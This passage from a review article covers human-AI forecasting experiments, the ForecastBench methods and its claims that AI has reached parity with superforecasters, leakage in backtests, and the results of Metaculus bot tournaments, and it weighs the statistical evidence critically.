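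Much real forecasting happens in meetings. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, added an AI agent to online groups of four or five baseball fans. The agent followed the chat, looked for gaps in what the group knew, searched the web and posted short facts with their sources, but was designed not to give opinions. Groups forecast 34 games over five sessions, with four and a half minutes per question. Half the groups had the agent for each question, and the halves swapped after every question. This let the researchers account for differences in how hard the games were to forecast and how well informed the groups were.

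When groups predicted which team would win and by how much, the agent reduced their average error by 25%, and the share of winners they picked correctly rose from 60.0% to 76.4%. The agent had no detectable effect when they predicted whether the total number of runs would be above or below a bookmakers' figure. Schumann and colleagues point out that people were much worse at predicting runs, and argue that the agent helps groups that already have some skill.

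Betting odds may be a better explanation. The researchers deliberately included some games with strong favourites, and an agent with web access could easily have found out which team was favoured. For total runs, the question already gave every group the bookmakers' figure, so the agent had less to add. If so, the agent helped by giving the groups a good existing forecast, which would be useful but would not be evidence that they reasoned better.

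Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, the company behind the chat platform. The platform's software inferred each group's forecast from its messages, so the scores depend partly on those inferences. The agent appeared to work better for forecasting winners than runs, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

In another design, AI agents and people trade in the same market. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran markets on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The agents were small trading programs, not language models, and had learned from 402 earlier replications. Human traders read the papers and bought contracts alongside the agents. These mixed markets generally matched or beat markets of agents alone, except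 in marketing and education. With five studies per field, one surprising replication could change a field's result.

A trader in such a market can respond to a price the agents have already moved, so the human and machine judgments are no longer independent. Chakravorti and colleagues cite an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made the crowd less accurate. One would expect this loss from the arithmetic of combining forecasts, but the trial with GPT-4-Turbo was inconclusive about whether it happens in forecasting.

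### People who copy, confirm or reason

An average can hide large differences in how people use the same tool. Ming (2026) tried to measure these differences in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, a pilot study released in July. She recruited people in Berkeley, California, by flyer and paid them $20 for each of three sessions. The main study had 78 participants, a little over half of them students, in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other fourteen could use one of four language models, ranging from small open models (Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters) to GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro.

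The questions were 30 Polymarket contracts about economics, business and international relations that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Each team received ten at random. Teammates could talk, but each person entered their own probability. Ming afterwards sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it. "Automators" took the model's answer with little thought of their own, "validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" went back and forth with it. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so someone who always answers 50% scores 25.

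| Forecaster | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who copied the AI | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

People who used the AI to confirm a guess did worse than people without AI, and worse than if they had said 50% every time. People who reasoned with the AI scored 3.8, where lower is better, and beat every model on its own. The best two models scored 4.6. Ming writes that this group matched or exceeded the market, but the market did slightly better, at 3.5.

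Ming did not assign people to these styles, so the table can't show that reasoning with an AI makes them more accurate. The comparison closest to an experiment covers all 42 people, and those with AI scored about 13.6 on average, against 14.7 for those without. The AI users' scores varied so widely that this gap could easily be chance. Ming also doesn't say whether she randomly assigned teams to the two conditions.

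The nine successful users may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored much higher than other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking, and somewhat higher on tests of reasoning. Among people without AI, higher scores on all of these measures were associated with greater accuracy. Among people with AI, Ming found that perspective-taking still predicted accuracy, though only weakly, while reasoning ability did not. She concludes that working well with an AI requires different qualities than forecasting well without one. Her data are consistent with that conclusion, but a sample of 42 people in 14 teams is too small to establish it.

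The scores vary surprisingly little. The confidence interval for people without AI runs only from 14.4 to 15.0, which implies that individual scores typically differed from the average by less than one point. A calibrated forecaster who always says 80% would score 4 when right and 64 when wrong, for an average of 16. Over ten questions, luck alone would move this person's score by seven or eight points. Ming notes the low variation as a limitation but doesn't explain it. She also excluded one participant whose Brier score was −0.005. A Brier score is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, which suggests an error in the data.

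The people who supposedly copied the AI scored 10.4, worse than the weakest of the four models (7.1), so they can't simply have entered the models' answers to the same questions. Polymarket's prices are public, so anyone who looked them up could have scored close to 3.5 without reasoning at all. Ming doesn't say whether participants could do this. She plans a larger replication that will define the styles in advance, assign them where possible, and set when people forecast relative to the market.

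A separate pool of 30 people used a "Socratic" model, the weakest of the open models, retrained to ask questions and withhold answers. Nine of them (30%) reasoned with it, and they scored 4.2. In the main study, nine of 42 people (21%) reasoned with the AI, but with so few people the difference could well be chance. Those who would otherwise have copied the Socratic model's answers had none to copy and scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Users disliked the model, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10, so people may stop using a tool that makes them do their own thinking.

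### When the AI is better than the person

A user who is less accurate than the AI can make its forecast worse by changing it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, by Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde, calls this an "augmentation trap". In their tournament, language models, 346 managers and three investors with business-school training predicted which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The predictions were made over three days in the autumn of 2025, while the projects were still raising money.

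The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the projects in an order that had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking. The best investor reached 0.45 and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Gemini put 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, and the best investor 67%. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, which was lower than Gemini's alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* recommends that people frame the questions, gather the information and act on the forecasts, and leave the evaluation to the model.

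However, nobody in this tournament received AI help. The researchers merged the rankings afterwards, so the investor could not learn from Gemini's reasons or notice anything they left out. The investors worked from 500-word summaries written by GPT-5 and could not use any technology. With only 30 projects, even the gap between Gemini and the best investor is not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the drop from 0.74 to 0.67 is much smaller than that gap.

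Finding the few projects that raise large sums also matters more to an investor than ranking all of them. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, although their overall ranking was barely better than chance. The best investor's top five raised 50% as much as the true top five. Whether human judgment helps can therefore depend on whether a decision requires ranking every option well or only finding the best few.

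Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in areas such as medical diagnosis and spotting fake reviews. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which is augmentation. But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations, so on average there was no synergy.

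People working with the AI did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people were the more accurate of the two, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

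The forecasting experiments mostly fit this pattern. GPT-4 predicted the behavioural results far better than the Auckland students, who improved when they used it but still did much worse than the model. In Ming's pilot, the models averaged 5.5 and the people who used them about 13.6, though her nine most successful users were the exception. By contrast, the forecasters who gained from SAGE's statistical predictions were skilled and worked on questions that such models often handle poorly.

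The pooled results may not fully apply to forecasting. The studies came out before most current language models, and their results varied enormously. In most of them, people chose between fixed options, while a forecaster can move a probability slightly towards the AI's. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, so giving forecasters the AI's reasons may not be enough to help them judge when it is wrong.

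In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts that suited each. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but far from statistically significant. Ming's notes describe a similar division among her successful users, who asked what might intervene or what the market had missed while the model handled the data. A trial could randomly assign people to divide the work this way, which would be a better test than sorting them afterwards by how they used the AI.

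*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which people with a language model considered a different range of factors in a strategic decision, and in different depth. Their predictions did not necessarily become more accurate, particularly under time pressure. Considering more possible outcomes could help people anticipate events even if their probability estimates stay the same, but accuracy scores don't measure that benefit.

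### Experts and newer models

The participants in the trials described here were mostly students and members of online panels, and a search for trials that gave AI help to superforecasters found none. This is a serious gap, because governments and companies that pay for forecasts would often give the tool to people with proven ability. The pooled experiments suggest that such people would know better than novices when to overrule the AI. But they have less to gain from it, since they already look up base rates and rarely make wild guesses.

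The search also found no trial known to use a model released in 2026. The largest randomised trial used a model from 2023 that couldn't search for news. A newer system would probably give better advice and so make the people who follow it more accurate. It would also outperform its user more often, and in earlier experiments people tended to lose accuracy when they overruled an AI that was better than they were.

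None of these researchers tested whether people forecast better after losing access to the AI. The baseball study came closest, because groups alternated between having the agent and not having it. But the researchers treated the questions without the agent as a baseline and did not test whether using it had a lasting effect.

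## Benchmarks that compare AI systems with superforecasters

How much a skilled forecaster can gain from AI advice depends partly on whether the AI forecasts better than she does. Many recent claims that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters are based on ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Tetlock, a member of the Institute, helped design the test. In July 2026 the Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters.

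### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks ForecastBench poses 500 yes/no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates with figures from public databases. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days of the previous year. Others concern share prices, economic statistics or sporting records. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER). Entrants can see each market question's price or crowd forecast from ten days before their own forecasts are due.

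Forecasters submit their predictions before anyone knows the answers, so no model can have learned them in training. But many of the market questions are nearly settled by then. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. In the round of 28 September 2025, for example, forecasters had to predict whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September, when only two days of that period remained.

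The human scores in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) come from one round in July 2024, when 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters forecast on a set of 200 questions. Each superforecaster had nine days to answer 20 assigned questions. About halfway through, the superforecasters could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and forecast on other questions. An average of eight superforecasters answered each question, and their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better). The public's median scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given the crowd forecasts on market questions, scored 0.122.

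The gap between the superforecasters and the best model widened when Karger and colleagues added questions about combinations of two events, such as a recession and a record high in share prices. The superforecasters had forecast only the single events, so the researchers multiplied those forecasts together as if the events were unrelated. The combined forecasts still scored better than the best model, at 0.076 compared with 0.130.

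### Comparing scores on different questions

The newest models have never answered the superforecasters' questions, so a comparison of plain averages would partly reflect which group had easier questions. Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores in a test of AI forecasters.

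ForecastBench therefore estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that from every forecaster's Brier score on it. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market's own price on the day forecasts were due. Dataset questions have no price, so the Institute fits a statistical model in which the score of forecaster i on question j is

score = aᵢ + gⱼ + noise

Here aᵢ is the forecaster's typical score and gⱼ is the question's difficulty. Forecasters who answered both old and new questions make the comparison possible, as in this invented example.

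| Forecaster | Score on 2024 questions | Score on 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Older model | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Newer model | – | 0.14 |

The older model scored 0.03 worse on the 2026 questions, so those questions appear to be 0.03 harder. Subtracting 0.03 from the newer model's score gives 0.11, which is 0.01 worse than the superforecasters' score. The real leaderboard links 2024 to 2026 through many models.

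The method assumes that the models linking the two periods were equally good in both. If the older model did worse in 2026 partly because its knowledge was out of date, the new questions will look harder than they are, and the newer model's adjusted score will be too favorable. To limit this error, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training data ends. According to Dominus, the Institute also tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

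Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173, which is their adjusted score. Adding back the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596. The square root of that is 0.244, and subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100 gives an index of 75.6 on market questions. The overall score weights market and dataset questions equally, so those 57 questions had the same total weight as the superforecasters' 521 resolved dataset forecasts.

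Kučinskas and colleagues at first described the index as a proper score. A reader pointed out that on a single question it depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which isn't a proper score, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction. The correction doesn't change the rankings, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

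The superforecasters' forecasts are the same in every row of this table. Their score changes because more questions resolve over time and because the Institute introduced the difficulty adjustment after the first test.

| Test | Superforecasters | Best AI entry |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 questions, unadjusted | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| October 2025, adjusted | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
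| March 2026, adjusted | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi AI and Grok 4.20) |

In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation had them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By March 2026 the projected date had moved to March 2027, or to May 2027 when Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated from the Brier Index instead. A trend that is linear on one scale is curved on the other, and nobody knows which scale progress follows.

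AI systems may have reached parity earlier than any of these central estimates. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI, a forecasting company, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first system the Institute had named as doing so.

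A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. It doesn't mean they are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can also miss a real difference. On market questions, Dominus estimates that Cassi beat the market's price by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). The two estimates should be roughly independent, since the questions don't overlap. If they are, Cassi could be anywhere from 0.020 worse than the superforecasters to 0.029 better. A deficit of 0.020 would be as large as GPT-4.5's overall gap in October 2025.

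To demonstrate parity, researchers would have to choose in advance a difference too small to matter, perhaps 0.005, and collect enough forecasts to rule out anything larger. The July p-values don't test this. The Institute calls parity likely and finds the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes further, saying that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. It cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, a live tournament.

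The evidence for AI is stronger on dataset questions. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that scores only those questions. Some may later drop below the superforecasters, because of the four Google DeepMind models that ranked above them on that leaderboard in March, only one still did in April.

The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A search found no published results from it.

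### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, has disputed these claims in several articles. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but much of its case comes from the Institute's own documents. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects most strongly to the fixed baseline, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 while AI developers keep submitting new versions. The Institute concedes that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time". Good Judgment thinks a new round like the last one would only produce another baseline that becomes outdated. For a while, though, people and current systems would be answering the same questions, so the comparison would not need a chain of older models to estimate the difference in difficulty.

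Good Judgment also complains in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters did not work in teams. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them confer for roughly the second half of the nine days. The conditions still fell short of Good Judgment's usual practice, in which 16 or more superforecasters work on a question and update their forecasts as news arrives. Teams forecast better than individuals in the Good Judgment Project, so the 2024 scores probably understate what a well-run team could do, though nobody has measured by how much.

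A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October results made the opposite complaint, that it is unfair to compare a single model with the median of several superforecasters. That was a reasonable objection for GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines models.

The choice of questions favours AI in ways the Forecasting Research Institute partly accepts. Dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating base rates, which language models do quickly and without tiring. The questions' sources and templates are also public, so developers can now tailor systems to them, whereas the superforecasters couldn't prepare this way in 2024. The Institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are effectively dataset questions, including two the Institute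 gave as examples, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The Institute planned new dataset questions for the autumn, but a benchmark that draws on public forecasting sites will still contain few of the questions that governments and companies pay forecasters to answer.

Entering many AI systems also raises the chance that one will score well by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one participant in the Institute's survey on when AI would win: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." If 100 equally good systems had independent errors, the best score would on average be about 2.5 standard errors better than that system's skill warranted. Systems that answer the same questions have correlated errors, so the real effect is smaller,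 but it can still make the top system look better than it is. Scoring Cassi's July system only on questions from later rounds would remove this advantage.

### Copying the market price

GPT-4.5 led the AI entries in October 2025 partly by staying close to the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. As Bastani and colleagues point out, this works because prediction markets are accurate, and it shows little about the model's own forecasting ability.

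Ordinary models forecast much better when they are given the market price. The Institute runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without it. Dominus calculates that on market questions they typically had a Brier Index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. In August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than that.

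Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored significantly worse than "the price they were handed". That description isn't quite accurate, because the test uses the market's price on the day forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate (0.0767 against 0.0843 on the same questions), so a system that copied the price in its prompt would also lose this comparison. The finding that three quarters of entries did no better than a copier is the fairer measure of how little most of them added.

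No forecaster beat the newer price by a statistically significant margin after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Without the correction, only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) clearly did. Dominus argues that these two results can be reported uncorrected because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is true of the superforecasters, who were the planned human comparison from the start, but the Institute picked out Cassi in July because it ranked so high among hundreds of entries, and that ranking was based on much of the same data.

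Even so, copying the price in the prompt can't explain Cassi's index of 76.6 on market questions, which is almost six points higher than copying would score. Cassi could have gained some of those points without much judgment, for example by finding a better price for the same event on a busier market, and the entrants don't publish enough detail to rule this out. The superforecasters also had the price, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their score of 75.6, like Cassi's, therefore measures what they added to a market forecast.

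Comparisons of the index between dates can mislead. In April 2026 Good Judgment noted that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Their index fell because the newer market questions were harder, which raised the average difficulty that the program adds back to everyone's score. AI also improved over those months. The newer market price would have scored 76.3 in April, slightly above the best AI, and 72.3 in August, more than four points below Cassi.

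In July 2026, the *Financial Times* made a narrower comparison, testing an AI forecaster against the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. It used past decisions from November 2024 onwards and took precautions against leaking the outcomes to the AI. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI was about as accurate as the market but no better. According to its reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, the AI had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so anyone who already watches those trackers would learn little from its probability.

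Good Judgment compares the AI's forecasts with those of its own superforecasters, who put the chance of a Fed rate cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. The Fed did cut, but when an event happens, a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score. Had the Fed held rates, the 100% forecast would have scored worse by a much larger margin. The Fed meets eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions. The test is better evidence of how the AI reached its forecasts than of who forecasts the Fed best.

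### Backtesting and leakage

A new ForecastBench entry doesn't appear on the main leaderboard for 50 days, and some questions won't resolve for a decade. Developers who want quicker results use backtesting, which means testing a system on questions that have already resolved while trying to hide the answers from it. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that a developer can wipe a bot's memory, change its instructions and run the same questions again, which is impossible with people. Many claims that AI matches human forecasters depend on backtesting, so their reliability depends on how well the answers were hidden.

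A model may have learned the outcome of a forecasting question in training. For example, a question written in 2023 about the 2024 US presidential election can't test the forecasting ability of a model whose training data includes the result. Zehan Li and colleagues found in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) that models told to forget an outcome can't reliably pretend not to know it. Developers therefore need questions that resolved after the training data ends, and fewer of these remain for each new model because its training data is more recent.

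Search can also reveal the answer, because a filter that admits only articles published before the forecast date will still admit an old page that someone edited afterwards. The choice of questions can reveal it too. Suppose a developer in 2026 tests only on resolved questions, and one of them is whether a certain treaty will be signed by 2030. If the treaty could still be signed until the deadline, the question could not have resolved as no by 2026, so the answer must be yes.

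In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, announced that its GPT-4o-based forecaster, "539", had matched or beaten the Metaculus crowd on past questions. Other researchers soon disputed the claim, partly because the system's searches could return information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues later argued in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such leaks make results on past questions hard to trust, and that even without leaks, good scores on these questions may not carry over to real forecasting.

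The AIA Forecaster, developed at the investment firm Bridgewater, is a more careful attempt. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* claimed results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on ForecastBench questions, and called this the first verifiable case of expert-level forecasting at scale. At the time, the best model on the Institute's own leaderboard was 25% worse than the superforecasters. The Bridgewater system could search for news and the leaderboard's standard models couldn't, so the discrepancy doesn't prove a leak.

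The system's developers built a program to detect search results that revealed outcomes, and they also ran the system on live markets, whose outcomes weren't yet known. They describe its live forecasts as highly competitive with the market, but call the sample modest. These checks make it unlikely that leaks explain all of the system's performance, but they don't establish parity with superforecasters, who weren't forecasting those markets. The claim of parity also rests on a failure to find a difference, as does the Institute's later result.

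One way to look for leaks is to compare forecasts made using news gathered at the time with forecasts made using news gathered afterwards. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions. Lu collected articles for 334 questions after the event, using a date filter, and saved articles for the other 130 on the day each question opened. The models did not score significantly better with the articles collected afterwards. However, the two sets contained different questions, and a sample of 130 could be too small to reveal a modest leak.

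Kevin Murphy measured how often information from after the forecast date leaked into a backtest of 400 ForecastBench questions. The backtest filtered searches by date, used a language model to screen the results, cut off data series at the forecast date, and blocked the sites used to resolve the questions. A second model then found later information in 1.5% of the search results that had passed. A system reads many results per question, so if the leaks were scattered at random, a forecast that drew on 50 results would have a 53% chance of including at least one leak. Many of these leaks would be harmless, since an article can postdate the forecast without giving away the answer.

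Murphy's system had a Brier Index of 73.3 in this test, compared with 70.8 for an earlier version of Cassi's system. A baseline that used only market prices and historical base rates, with no language model, scored 69.9. Murphy's lead over the baseline was statistically significant, though not on market questions alone, and Cassi's lead was not significant. But Murphy ran his system after the outcomes were known, while Cassi had submitted its forecasts beforehand, so any leaked information that got past Murphy's filters would have helped only his system.

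## Live tournaments and markets

Forecasters in a live tournament submit their probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, which rules out the leaks that make backtests hard to trust. A developer also has to commit to one version of her system in advance, whereas in a backtest she could try twenty and publish the best score. But questions take weeks or months to resolve, and tournaments rarely have more than a few hundred, so luck has a large effect on the results.

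Much of the live evidence comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast events in politics, economics, science and technology. Since 2024 it has run tournaments for "bots", its word for AI forecasters. In February 2026 it launched FutureEval (Metaculus, 2026), which combines these tournaments with forecasts from skilled people and a leaderboard of well-known models that are all given the same fixed prompt.

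### The peer score

Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 100% scores 0, and lower probabilities get negative scores. This log score is proper, like the Brier score, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't.

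The peer score compares a forecaster with others who forecast the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between that forecaster's log score and each of the others'.

| Forecast | Log score | Average of the other two | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.22 | −0.60 | +38 |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.46 | −5 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.37 | −33 |

Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so easy questions don't raise everyone's score. But the same forecast scores higher against weak opponents than strong ones, so peer scores from different tournaments aren't comparable.

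In its ordinary tournaments, Metaculus averages each forecaster's peer score over the whole time a question is open, counting it as zero before their first forecast, and ranks forecasters by their total across all questions. Someone who averages 20 points on 30 questions totals 600 and ranks below someone who averages 14 points on 50 questions and totals 700. A good forecaster therefore gains a lot by forecasting early and on every question.

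The bot tournaments score each forecast once, when the question closes. To compare two teams, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score, which on a yes/no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If an event happens after the bots said 60% and the professionals said 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22.

### Professionals against bots

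Metaculus selects its Pro Forecasters for their records on the site and for how clearly they explain their reasoning. In spring 2026, ten of them forecast 99 questions from the bot tournament. That season's questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots couldn't see them and submitted their forecasts in the last 90 minutes, when slightly more news was available.

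Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. It chose the ten bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky answers to the questions in the comparison. The table shows the results Metaculus reports for this season and the four earlier ones. Negative scores mean the pros did better.

| Season | Bots' average score against the pros | 95% confidence interval |
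|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means the pros typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. A score of −1.25 corresponds to 50.6% instead of 50%.

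The pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons. The bots seemed to fall further behind in 2025, but the intervals are so wide that a constant true score of −15 would fit all four results. The spring 2026 interval, however, doesn't overlap with either 2025 interval, so the bots almost certainly gained on the pros.

The spring interval is also less than half as wide as the previous season's, although the two seasons had similar numbers of questions (99 and 93), so the gap between the teams must have varied much less from question to question. The bots may have begun to forecast more like the pros, or the questions may have been less likely to produce disagreement.

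The difference in spring 2026 was not statistically significant, but the interval still allows for a deficit of almost five points. Metaculus reports that the pros scored better on 64% of the questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in a hundred. The average gap was small because the bots tended to win by larger margins.

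Nine of the ten pros individually beat every bot. Bots did better in teams. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because the added bots were weaker forecasters.

These comparisons don't show how well people forecast without AI. In a review of 11 of its own analyses, Metaculus (2026) notes that human forecasters, including its pros, use language models. Some of the pros' accuracy may therefore come from AI, and a tournament that scores only final forecasts can't measure how much.

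### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions. Most entrants are people, and bots can enter but can't win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). Bots have done better in the Cup than in the team comparisons. Mantic's system came fourth in autumn 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 people took the first two places and a system from Preseen, another forecasting startup, came third. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%.

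A bot won the summer Cup, which ended in September 2026. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would reach at least five people who hadn't been passengers. Hindustan Times reports that the winner, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. It beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A search found no result from an autumn 2026 Cup, and no comparison with the pros later than spring 2026.

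Differences in timing and human opponents help reconcile the Cup results with the pro comparisons. In spring 2026, people led narrowly in both. The summer Cup came later, when developers had newer models. It also set bots against anyone who chose to enter, competing for a shared $5,000, rather than against a team of ten selected professionals who could discuss each question.

Rankings also depend on how many questions each entrant answers. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus runs came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants forecast more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot beat 21 of them. In summer 2025, an earlier version came 37th of 551 overall and 37th of the 51 most active entrants. Most of the people these bots beat had skipped many questions and scored zero on each one they skipped. A bot can also forecast soon after a question opens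 and revise its answer at any hour, while people have to fit forecasting around the rest of their lives. Answering many questions and updating quickly are useful to an organisation that wants forecasts on many subjects, but they don't show better judgment on a single question.

Fifty questions are also too few to separate the best entrants. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, the top ten bots averaged between 13 and 19 points per question, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide after nearly 300 questions. With fifty questions, the intervals would be about 21 points wide, several times the gap between first and tenth place. This comparison is rough because the Cup scores forecasts over time, but it suggests that the order of the top few places is mostly luck.

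The standings changed a lot between seasons, as one would expect if luck matters this much. Only two of the people in the spring Cup's top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's systems had fallen to 40th. A superforecaster who works with Preseen wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that recent tournament placings are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

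Repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single win. Liang's bot was also leading a separate, AI-only Metaculus tournament when he won the Cup. The bot GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 bot tournament and had come ninth of 2,975 entrants in a contest on the events of 2025, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports. Several AI systems now clearly forecast better than most people in public tournaments. It remains uncertain, as it does on ForecastBench, whether they beat the best human forecasters.

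### What made the bots better

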